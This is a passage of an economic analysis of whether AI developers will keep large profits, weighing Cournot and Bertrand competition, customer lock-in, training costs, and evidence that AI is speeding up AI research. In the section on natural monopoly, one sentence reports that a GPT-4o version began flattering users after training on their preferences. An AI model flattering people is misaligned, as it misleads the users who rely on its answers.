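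Some rivals have other reasons to build models. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who studies the economics of AI at Stanford, describes China's open-weight models as industrial policy. He argues that a company like Alibaba can give its models away and earn money from the cloud services that run them, while China gains partnerships abroad and some protection against American export controls. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a group of middle-sized powers to fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive. Other companies may build models because they hope to lead the next round of development.

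These motives explain why good models might stay available just behind the frontier. They give less reason to expect this if catching up becomes so expensive that neither a cloud company nor a group of governments will pay for it.

AI that improves itself might make catching up easier. The leading companies use similar chips and train on much of the same public data. If each had a system that could improve its own software, those systems might all find about equally good methods, given enough time and computing power. The companies would then differ mainly in things like the price of electricity, and competition would push their profit margins towards zero. In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach similarly thinks that several companies would probably reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the same time, and that its price would then fall towards the cost of running it.

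Even if competition eventually removes the profits, the argument does not establish how long that would take. A company that was the only seller of AGI for a few months might bring in hundreds of billions of dollars. At $3 a task, it could earn $500 billion in six months if customers bought tasks at a rate of 333 billion a year. The leader could also use its head start to move further ahead, or to gain political power that outlasted its technical advantage. Companies would also still hold private data about how people use their products, and profit from that data would count under a windfall clause.

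### Whether volume can make up for thin margins

AI companies could in principle accept a small profit on each task and sell far more of them. Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much the companies would have to sell, using projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering this over five years would take profits of $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. At a net margin of 5%, that requires revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

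This calculation probably counts the investment twice. Net profit is what remains after all costs, including depreciation, which spreads the price of a data centre over the years the company uses it. A company that writes off its data centres over five years and still reports a 5% net margin has already covered their price. Narayanan and Kapur's method requires it to cover the price again out of profit.

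Suppose instead that electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. Repaying $4 trillion in five equal annual instalments then requires $1.06 trillion a year, and repaying $8 trillion requires $2.11 trillion. Revenue would have to be about $2.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the original range. That would still be a lot of new business, given that Graylin puts the whole world market for IT and software at $5 trillion to $6 trillion.

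The result also depends on how long the equipment lasts. The range would be $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion if it lasted ten years, and $3.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion if it lasted three. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that accounting depreciation hides the true cost of replacing equipment, which lets companies price aggressively while their accounts look healthy. If so, the shorter lifetime may be the better assumption.

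Under strict Bertrand competition, companies would make no profit on any task, so no volume of tasks would make them profitable. Investors would lose their money, as the builders of some earlier infrastructure did. Even if the companies reached the revenue in Narayanan and Kapur's calculation, a trust would collect little. The companies' combined profit would be $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year. If three signatories shared it equally, they would together owe between $4.4 billion and $12.4 billion.

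Graylin doubts that demand will grow fast enough to sustain the profits. He argues that most buyers will settle for a cheap model that is good enough, and notes that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, cost $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He disputes the belief that the first company to reach AGI will capture roughly the world's whole white-collar wage bill, about $30 trillion a year.

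Graylin also expects demand for AI to level off, as demand for energy did. In the nineteenth century, more efficient use of coal increased total consumption, an effect known as the Jevons paradox, but energy use per person in rich countries eventually stopped growing. Once demand for AI levelled off, companies would face falling revenue while each new model cost more to train.

Demirer and colleagues' estimates give this some support. They found that when a provider cut its price for a model by 10%, usage rose by slightly more than 10%, which leaves revenue about the same. Some of that usage probably came from other providers of the same model, so demand across the whole market may respond even less. But these are short-run estimates, and companies need time to find new uses for cheaper AI. Narayanan and Kapur think extra demand could more than make up for lower prices. The comparison with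 energy is also weaker than Graylin suggests, because a household has a limited need for heating, while AI agents can keep working even when nobody reads most of their output.

Graylin's main historical example is Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. Its shares fell by at least 86% after March 2000 and did not return to their peak until December 2025, although its revenue kept growing and its profits recovered. Cisco's history is a good warning to investors about paying too much for shares, but it is poor evidence that a company's profits, on which a windfall clause depends, will disappear.

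### Who receives the gains

If AI companies cannot keep the value they create, it goes first to the firms that use AI. Suppose an insurer pays $50 to have an employee process a claim, and AI can do it for $2, saving the insurer $48. When other insurers adopt the same technology, they can undercut one another on premiums until most of the saving has passed to policyholders. In Graylin's example, if AI let bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition would push the price of a $4 loaf towards 40 cents.

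How quickly customers benefit depends on competition in each industry. A drug company that uses AI to discover a medicine could keep much of the gain until its patent expires. Firms that reorganise their work well may also stay ahead for years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point to American hospitals, where the government spent $27 billion from 2009 to digitise patient records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day completing these records.

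Graylin supports his claim with *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, in which Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations. They interviewed executives and project leaders for at least an hour per company and used internal documents. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% where people had to approve every output. Graylin concludes that the 71% gain goes to the firm using the AI, not to the company that built the model.

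The figures cannot establish that. They compare two ways of supervising AI, and Pereira and colleagues say the difference may partly reflect different kinds of tasks. A productivity gain also does not show how much of the resulting money a firm paid to its AI supplier. The researchers acknowledge that they chose only successful projects and relied mainly on what participants told them. Interviews like these can show how managers choose and use AI, but not how often AI succeeds across the economy or who ends up with the profit.

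In 42% of the deployments in the study, the model was fully interchangeable, and in 19% it was critical. For routine work such as sorting customer requests, 71% of deployments treated models as interchangeable. For advanced work such as complex coding, only 18% did, and 35% considered the choice critical. More than two-thirds of the companies that discussed their selection criteria said they chose mainly for capability, not cost. Competition may therefore remove profits from routine work well before it removes them from the hardest tasks, where customers will pay more for the best model.

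At a conference in September 2026, business customers said open-source models and price cuts by Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them control costs while getting as much or more out of AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

Lower prices also reduce the deadweight loss of monopoly pricing, which a windfall trust cannot do. But they help people in proportion to how much they buy, so someone who has lost a job to AI may gain very little. Graylin therefore proposes taxes on automation, such as a surcharge on each token, to pay for a basic income and retraining. A tax on tokens would raise money even if no AI company made a profit.

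## The view that a few companies keep moderate profits for a long time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects three or perhaps four companies to supply most of the world's AI, with profit margins that are neither enormous nor zero. He made this forecast in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. If he is right, AI profits could last a long time without reaching the level at which a windfall clause would require large payments.

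Amodei has an interest in this question because Anthropic would be one of the few suppliers, and it filed to sell shares to the public later that year. His forecast also suits both investors, who want healthy margins, and antitrust authorities, who want competition. He remarked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". His figures were illustrative and were not taken from Anthropic's accounts.

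### Why Amodei expects three or four suppliers

In Amodei's view, monopolies like Facebook's usually come from network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. He says AI instead has high entry costs, which tend to leave an industry with a few suppliers, as in cloud computing. A newcomer might need $100 billion, and its backers would have to bet that it could match the skills of existing companies. Its entry would then lower the profit margins that had attracted it.

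He also thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini, for instance, are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles. A customer who prefers one of them will pay somewhat more for it.

To show how such a company could make money, Amodei imagines one that spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half of it on training and half on inference. The $50 billion of inference brings in $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If *m* is the gross margin on inference (the share of revenue left after running costs) and *s* is the share of computing power that goes to training, and if the company has no other costs, then

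profit = computing bill × (*m* − *s*) / (1 − *m*)

The company makes money as long as *m* is larger than *s*. In the example, *m* is two-thirds and *s* is a half. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic was training more heavily than that in the first half of 2026, when less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill went on serving customers. If the rest all went on research, a margin of two-thirds would not have covered the bill.

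Companies have to order data centres a year or two before they know how much customers will buy, so Amodei expects profits to swing widely. If customers in his example used $70 billion of computing power instead of $50 billion, the company would make a profit of $110 billion but have only $30 billion of computing power left for research. If they used only $30 billion, it would lose $10 billion and have plenty of computing power for its next model. Worse years may therefore follow a very profitable one.

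Patel asked why a company that believed in rapid AI progress would use only half of its computing power for training. Amodei replied that the returns to training diminish. Raising training's share from 50% to 70% would cost another $20 billion and provide only 1.4 times as much computing power for training, which might improve the model very little. The company might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers.

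That reply is less convincing for a company with close rivals. Its lead determines what it can charge, so even a slight improvement can be worth a lot. Amodei himself expects companies to push up one another's research budgets. If they do so until *s* equals *m*, profit falls to zero, even though inference still earns a high margin.

### What Cournot competition predicts

Amodei said he had in mind the textbook model of Cournot competition, which the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each company decides how much to supply, given what the others supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. In Bertrand's model, companies choose their prices instead.

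Suppose three equal companies share a market. If one of them supplies an extra unit, it earns the price of that unit, but the extra supply also lowers the price of every other unit. The company bears a third of that loss and its rivals bear the rest, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and so would supply less.

A company selling *q* units out of a total of *Q* expands until its gain on one more unit equals its loss on the units it already sells:

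price − marginal cost = *q* × (fall in price caused by one more unit)

Dividing both sides by the price turns the right-hand side into the company's market share, *q*/*Q*, divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With equal companies, each one's share is 1 divided by their number, so

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (number of firms × demand elasticity)

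The table applies this formula to a task that costs $2 to run, with an elasticity of 1.5. It assumes a monopolist would sell 100 billion tasks a year. Profit here means income minus running costs, before subtracting any spending on training.

| Number of companies | Price | Margin | Tasks sold (billions) | Combined profit | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | 67% | 100 | $400 billion | $400 billion |
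| 2 | $3.00 | 33% | 283 | $283 billion | $141 billion |
| 3 | $2.57 | 22% | 356 | $204 billion | $68 billion |
| 4 | $2.40 | 17% | 395 | $158 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $2.14 | 7% | 469 | $67 billion | $7 billion |

Three companies keep a margin, as Amodei says, but a much smaller one than the 67% that the company in his example earns on inference. In the table, only the monopolist earns that much. Three equal companies would reach 67% if the elasticity were 0.5, meaning that customers hardly reacted to price, but Demirer and colleagues estimated it at slightly above 1 for AI models. At 1.1, the three companies' margin would be 30%, and they could use at most 30% of their computing power for training without losing money. The rest of Amodei's margin would have to come from differences between the models, or from customers who cannot easily leave.

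Whether AI companies compete in Cournot's way or Bertrand's depends largely on whether they have spare capacity. In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that companies which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up charging Cournot's prices, because none of them has the capacity to serve every customer. Amodei's account fits this well, since the companies in it order computing power before they know what demand will be. They can also use idle chips for research instead of selling the output cheaply. If chips became so plentiful that each company could serve the whole market and still do all the research it wanted, the price would fall towards $2.

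### Who pays for the next model

If prices fall to the cost of running a model, companies earn nothing to pay for training the next one. Suppose staying at the frontier costs each company $50 billion a year, including a normal return for its investors. At a price of $2, which only covers the running cost, every company loses the whole $50 billion. Some stop training, their models fall behind, and their customers leave. The price recovers as the number of serious suppliers shrinks.

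In the table, four companies each earn $40 billion above running costs but spend $50 billion on training, so each loses $10 billion. Once one drops out, the remaining three each earn $68 billion and have $18 billion left after training, so the market settles at three companies.

This is a good argument that a price equal to running costs cannot last while companies keep training new models, but a weaker argument for monopoly profit. Of the $204 billion that the three companies earn above running costs, $150 billion is quasi-rent, which only repays what they spent on training, and the remaining $54 billion is monopoly rent. If training cost each company $65 billion a year instead of $50 billion, they would still charge $2.57 and earn a 22% margin, but their combined monopoly rent would be only $9 billion. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only prices and running costs.

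The three companies keep their rent only because a fourth would make a loss. If training cost slightly less than $40 billion a year, a fourth company could enter profitably. Three companies can therefore earn at most about $28 billion each in this example. A windfall clause would count only what remains after training, provided the companies record training as a cost in the same year.

The argument also assumes that every supplier has to recover its costs by selling AI. Cloud companies and governments that have other reasons to pay for models don't have to. If their models keep prices low, the companies that depend on selling access will leave the market. Even without such rivals, a price war could last for years if each company expected the others to give up first.

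### Profits that each new model renews

A company can keep earning for years even if rivals match each of its models within months. Amodei describes a model that cost $1 billion to train and $1 billion in inference, and brought in $4 billion of revenue, for a profit of $2 billion. But while it was on sale, the company spent $10 billion training its successor, so it lost money overall.

In this example, each dollar spent on training earns three dollars after running costs. If each new model costs *g* times as much to train as the last, the company has 3 − *g* dollars left over for each dollar it spent training the last one. It makes two dollars if training costs stay the same and breaks even if they triple from one model to the next. If it trained one new model a year and its training costs quadrupled each year, it would lose a dollar for every dollar it spent training the last model. Anthropic's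 total spending on computing power has been growing that fast, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

Amodei expects this growth to slow because the economy cannot grow as fast. He says computing power is growing about threefold a year, while AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year. Once the cost of training levels off, companies would keep improving their algorithms and releasing better models, but each model would bring in more than enough money to pay for the next.

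Patel objected that this requires progress never to stop. He suggested that a company that stopped training would profit for about two months and then lose its advantage. Amodei disagreed and pointed to the cost of entry and the differences between models.

Narayanan and Kapur share part of Patel's doubt. They describe the leading companies as stuck on an "upgrade treadmill", reinvesting all their revenue in training and then borrowing or raising more. Amodei expects profits to appear when the treadmill slows, because companies will no longer have to spend several times as much on each new model. Narayanan and Kapur consider the leading models largely interchangeable already, so they expect competition to then push the price of inference towards its running cost, which would remove the profit margin too. Both effects are plausible, and the second could be quick. If the best open-weight models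 are only months behind when the frontier stops moving, their makers would need only months to catch up. After that, a company could keep its profits only if customers had a reason to stay other than a better model.

Renewal prolongs the profits that would fund a windfall trust but does not increase them. The clause counts a company's total profits, whose persistence rate may stay close to 1 even if the profit on each model disappears within a year. But the several suppliers in Amodei's account would have to share the money. He finds it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before 2030. If three equal signatories shared $3 trillion in annual revenue and kept a third of it as profit, as in his example, each would earn $333 billion. In a world economy of $120 trillion, they would together owe $6.4 billion a year. Over 20 years the trust would receive $128 billion, about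 half of what a single company with $2.4 trillion in profit would owe for one year.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies will make lasting profits from the products they build around their models. A business that just sends questions to a model can quickly switch to another, but it would find it harder to replace a system that stores its documents and past conversations and has its procedures built in. OpenAI's company knowledge feature and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are early products of this kind.

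The most ambitious version is a "digital worker", an AI agent that belongs to a team and takes on work much as an employee would. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. An agent like this picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, such as who approves what and why a project failed last year. Unless the customer can transfer that knowledge to another supplier's agent, it is lost when the agent is dismissed, which makes switching hard. The market is also far larger, because companies spend much more on wages than on software. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapur expect customers to resist digital workers more than any other product.

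Habit, attachment and trust can also keep customers from switching. Employees who learn to direct one company's agents would have to learn again with another's, and may lose the ability to do the work unaided. Some users become attached to a particular model's manner, and protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. Clients also tend to stay with a supplier they trust for work such as legal advice, where they struggle to judge quality even afterwards.

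Suppose a firm buys a million tasks a year, and switching to a rival supplier would cost it $3 million in staff time and disruption. If the firm compares costs over three years, its current supplier can charge up to $1 more per task than the rival without losing the firm's business. If each task costs $2 to run and the rival sells at cost, the supplier can earn a margin of up to 33%, which is higher than the margin for three companies in the Cournot table.

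Not all of that extra dollar is monopoly rent, because suppliers know what a captive customer is worth and will compete to win it with discounts or free engineers. If a supplier gives away $3 million to sign up the firm, the higher price later only repays that. Lock-in is most profitable for suppliers that won their customers cheaply before rivals saw their value, or that already sell them something else. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in office software that companies already buy, and Google can do the same with Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI have to compete with these bundles, often while renting computing power from Microsoft and Google.

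Customers can also defend themselves by insisting on the right to take their data elsewhere before they sign a long contract, as large companies often do. Much of the information that would tie them to an AI supplier sits in older systems run by Salesforce, Workday or SAP, which AI companies cannot easily access. If open standards let any agent work with these systems, customers will still be able to switch agents. Narayanan and Kapur want competition authorities to press for such standards before customers become dependent.

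Lock-in also matters for Amodei's comparison with the cloud. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the cloud companies' lasting margins partly to charges for moving data out, services that work on only one cloud, and contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend. High entry costs alone may not have sustained those margins. They also say enterprise software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades by similar means, so if AI companies can lock in customers the same way, their profits could long outlast any technical lead.

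### How high the barrier to entry is

Amodei's forecast of three or four suppliers depends on entry staying expensive. In the Cournot example, if the annual cost of training fell from $50 billion to $5 billion, the market could support 11 companies instead of three. The price would fall only from $2.57 to $2.13, but the companies' combined monopoly rent would fall from $54 billion to about $6 billion.

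Anthropic's figures suggest that training a leading model costs less than outsiders had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan said algorithmic progress had improved the models more than raw computing power had (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). For example, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage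 of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

A formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) implies that 10^26 operations cost roughly $120 million to $560 million, given the paper's ranges for chip rental prices and for how efficiently companies use the chips. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be higher, but it would still be a tiny part of the $100 billion that Amodei's newcomer needs.

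However, the final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing power for research in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, producing training data and models that OpenAI never released. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12% and 23%. Kaplan's figure also covers most but not all of Anthropic's models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest may well have exceeded 10^26 operations.

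Keeping up with the leaders may stay expensive even as training gets cheaper, because they can spend what they save on more experiments. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. To overtake the leaders, a newcomer would have to match this spending or know something they don't.

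Following a few months behind is much cheaper than leading. A follower can see which ideas worked, skip many of the failed experiments, and train its model on the leaders' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and they consider the evidence inconclusive. Z.ai's total spending was still far lower than OpenAI's. It spent $216 million on computing power for research in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of OpenAI's figure for 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks by October 2026 and only about half a year behind the closed models. Z.ai has probably raised its spending since 2025, but matching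 OpenAI's 2024 figure would have taken a more than twentyfold increase.

So companies seem to face a high barrier to joining the leaders, but only a low one to following them. Amodei's three or four suppliers could keep good margins on work for which customers insist on the best model, while followers compete away the profits on everything else.

Several other companies could afford to try for the lead. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than the 20% to 30% that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI combined. A newcomer without its own chips would find it harder. Investors have been willing to lend against Anthropic's promises of future payment, but Epoch AI notes that Google and the chip designer Broadcom made those payments more dependable. A company with no customers would need a similarly strong backer.

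If algorithms matter more than computing power, the barrier also depends on how well companies keep secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A secret method protects profits as well as an expensive data centre would, but only until rivals discover it. Patel argued that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms.

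Some methods are of little use to a small company even after they spread. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Such improvements widen the gap between large and small developers.

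Amodei accepts that the barrier might fall if AI models learn to build new models by themselves, because that ability could spread through the whole economy. He thinks every other industry would then lose its protection too, and that this would happen well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel replied that AI research might be among the first industries to open up, since it depends heavily on intelligence, which would by then be abundant.

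## The view that one company pulls ahead and keeps its profits

If AI models learn to do AI research, the company with the best models will also have the best researchers. Its models could then improve faster than its rivals', and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. That company might keep most of the industry's profits for many years, and a windfall trust would collect more from that than from any other outcome.

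### How a lead could grow

Research takes ideas and the computing power to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI models. If a new model made the leader's researchers twice as productive, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubled its research computing power, the two changes together would double the speed of progress.

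By the same formula, a leader with three times its rival's computing power and equally productive researchers would progress 1.6 times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more computing power.

A leader can also use its best model internally before selling it. Until the model is on sale, rivals can't do research with it or train on its answers. Suppose the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival needs another six months to match it. The rival then matches each model nine months after the leader's own researchers start using it. The delay makes sense for the leader only if the faster research is worth more than three months of lost sales.

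Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If better models speed up research more than this slows it down, a small head start can become a very large one. Otherwise, the leader slows down while its rivals still have easier discoveries to make.

So far, early leaders in AI have not stayed ahead. In 2017 Google had the most computing power, plenty of money and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI then had more revenue than Anthropic, but by Todd's figures its revenue grew three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's grew tenfold. But most of this happened before AI did much AI research, so it is only weak evidence against the view that a leading company could use its AI to stay ahead.

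### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

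METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of the tasks had clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

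METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli argues that it should also have allowed for the computing power used to test researchers' ideas. A company has good reason to buy more of this computing power when its researchers become more productive. After allowing for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The split matters for whether a company can keep its lead, because a rival with enough money can buy computing power but not a model that the leader keeps to itself.

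Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In an amended stock-market filing that November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

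In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

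The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

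These statements could both be true, because AI can do much of the work without speeding up progress if computing power limits research. The October report was also based on a measured index, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving a judgement about causes. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google's has not changed, Anthropic may be starting to pull away, but if Google is now speeding up too, at least two companies benefit from the same feedback.

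### What a faster pace does to a lead

Suppose the leader and its rival each gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and the leader is 5 points ahead. The table shows what could happen over the next year if progress sped up.

| What changes | Leader's gain per year | Rival's gain per year | Gap after a year | Time the rival needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 10 points | 5 points | 6 months |
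| Both double their pace | 20 points | 20 points | 5 points | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 20 points | 10 points | 15 points | 18 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the rival copies each model after 6 months | 20 points | 15 points in the first year, then 20 | 10 points | 6 months |

If both companies double their pace, the rival matches each of the leader's models in half the time, which would halve the monopoly rent from each model. The rival in the last row speeds up only because the models it copies are improving faster. It gains 5 points in the first six months, when it copies models made at the old pace, and 10 in the next six. The rival still needs six months to collect answers and train on them, so the leader's model gives customers twice as much extra capability as before, and they may pay more for it.

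METR compared Anthropic's pace mainly with Anthropic's past pace, so its estimate could fit any of the last three rows, and only the third of those describes a company pulling away.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

One company could also win because of costs, even if AI did not speed up research at all. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and two firms would split that quantity into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is

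*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Economists call such costs subadditive. In the earlier example, where training a model costs $10 billion, one company can supply 200 billion answers for $12 billion. Two companies that each train a model would together spend $22 billion to supply the same number, because they would pay for training twice.

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has costs of this kind. He added that a popular product collects more user data, which the company can use to improve the product and attract still more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, *Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) disputes both arguments. Goldstein and Salib list related analyses by several economists, including Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), and object that this work predates DeepSeek's cheap models and the shift to reinforcement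 learning.

Their first point about costs is that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They cite a guess of $1 billion for training GPT-5, about $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models, and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These figures show that the market can support several companies, but not that two suppliers would be more efficient than one. They also leave out most of what companies spend on research.

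Falling training costs are a better argument against this view. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. They compare this to a railway whose competitors' cost of laying the same track halves every eight months, so the first company would not keep its monopoly for long.

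They also argue that a rival can get close to the leader with much less computing power, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more. If performance rose with the 0.1 power of computing power, doubling performance would take about 1,000 times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's would reach 79% of its performance. The same relationship limits how much performance the leader can buy with its profits. But the missing 21% could be worth a great deal if an AI agent needed it to finish a job without help.

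But costs halve for everyone only if better methods spread. If the leading company's AI found new methods and the company kept them secret, only its own costs would fall. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive on user data. Reinforcement learning relies on problems whose answers a computer can check, so engineers who build good practice problems matter more than a large number of users. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from people at work could become important again for jobs such as an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by watching someone work and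 giving them instructions.

They also describe a future in which AI companies continue to compete. The world economy grows by 10% a year to $672 trillion by 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at a profit margin of 1%. Each makes a profit of $100 billion, or about 0.015% of gross world product. None of them would pay anything to a windfall trust under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative function.

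### What a sole supplier could charge

Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* quotes and criticises the economist Justin Wolfers's example of an AI monopoly. If a worker earns $500 a week, a monopolist can charge the employer $499 for an AI that does the same job. The employer saves a dollar, the worker loses the job, and the AI company gets nearly all the money. If this happened across the economy, the company would take in a large part of world output.

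But wages for that work would fall below $500. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. When most firms have replaced their unskilled workers with AI, those workers look for jobs elsewhere and their wages fall. Firms could then hire people for less than before, so the monopolist has to lower its price to keep those firms as customers.

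Suppose a firm needs $20 of skilled work and $30 of unskilled work to make one unit of its product, and AI replaces the unskilled work. The AI monopolist can at first charge the firm up to $30 per unit. If unskilled wages fall by a third, it can charge no more than $20.

The monopolist can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access. If *m* is the firm's cost per unit without AI, *w* is the wage cost that remains with AI, *F* is its other fixed costs and *A* is the access fee, the highest usage fee it will accept is

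*m* × (*F* / (*F* + *A*))^(1/(σ − 1)) − *w*

Here σ measures how readily customers switch between different firms' products. In the example, after wages fall, *m* is $40 and *w* is $20. If σ is 2, *F* is $9 million and *A* is $1 million, the highest usage fee is $16 per unit instead of $20. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist would usually charge both fees.

Falling wages would greatly reduce what a company pays into a windfall trust. Suppose a company replaces work that cost employers $3 trillion a year, charges them the full $3 trillion and spends $200 billion running its models. In a $120 trillion economy, it earns $2.8 trillion in profit and owes the trust $330.8 billion. If wages for that work fall by a third, its revenue can't exceed $2 trillion. Its profit falls to $1.8 trillion and its payment to $130.8 billion, a drop of 60%.

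In the model, a firm either adopts AI completely or not at all, so higher AI prices would not bring the workers' jobs back unless they rose enough for firms to return to human labour. Below that point, raising them mostly makes products more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton call this a "double harm" to displaced workers, who may lose income when AI arrives and then pay more for what they buy.

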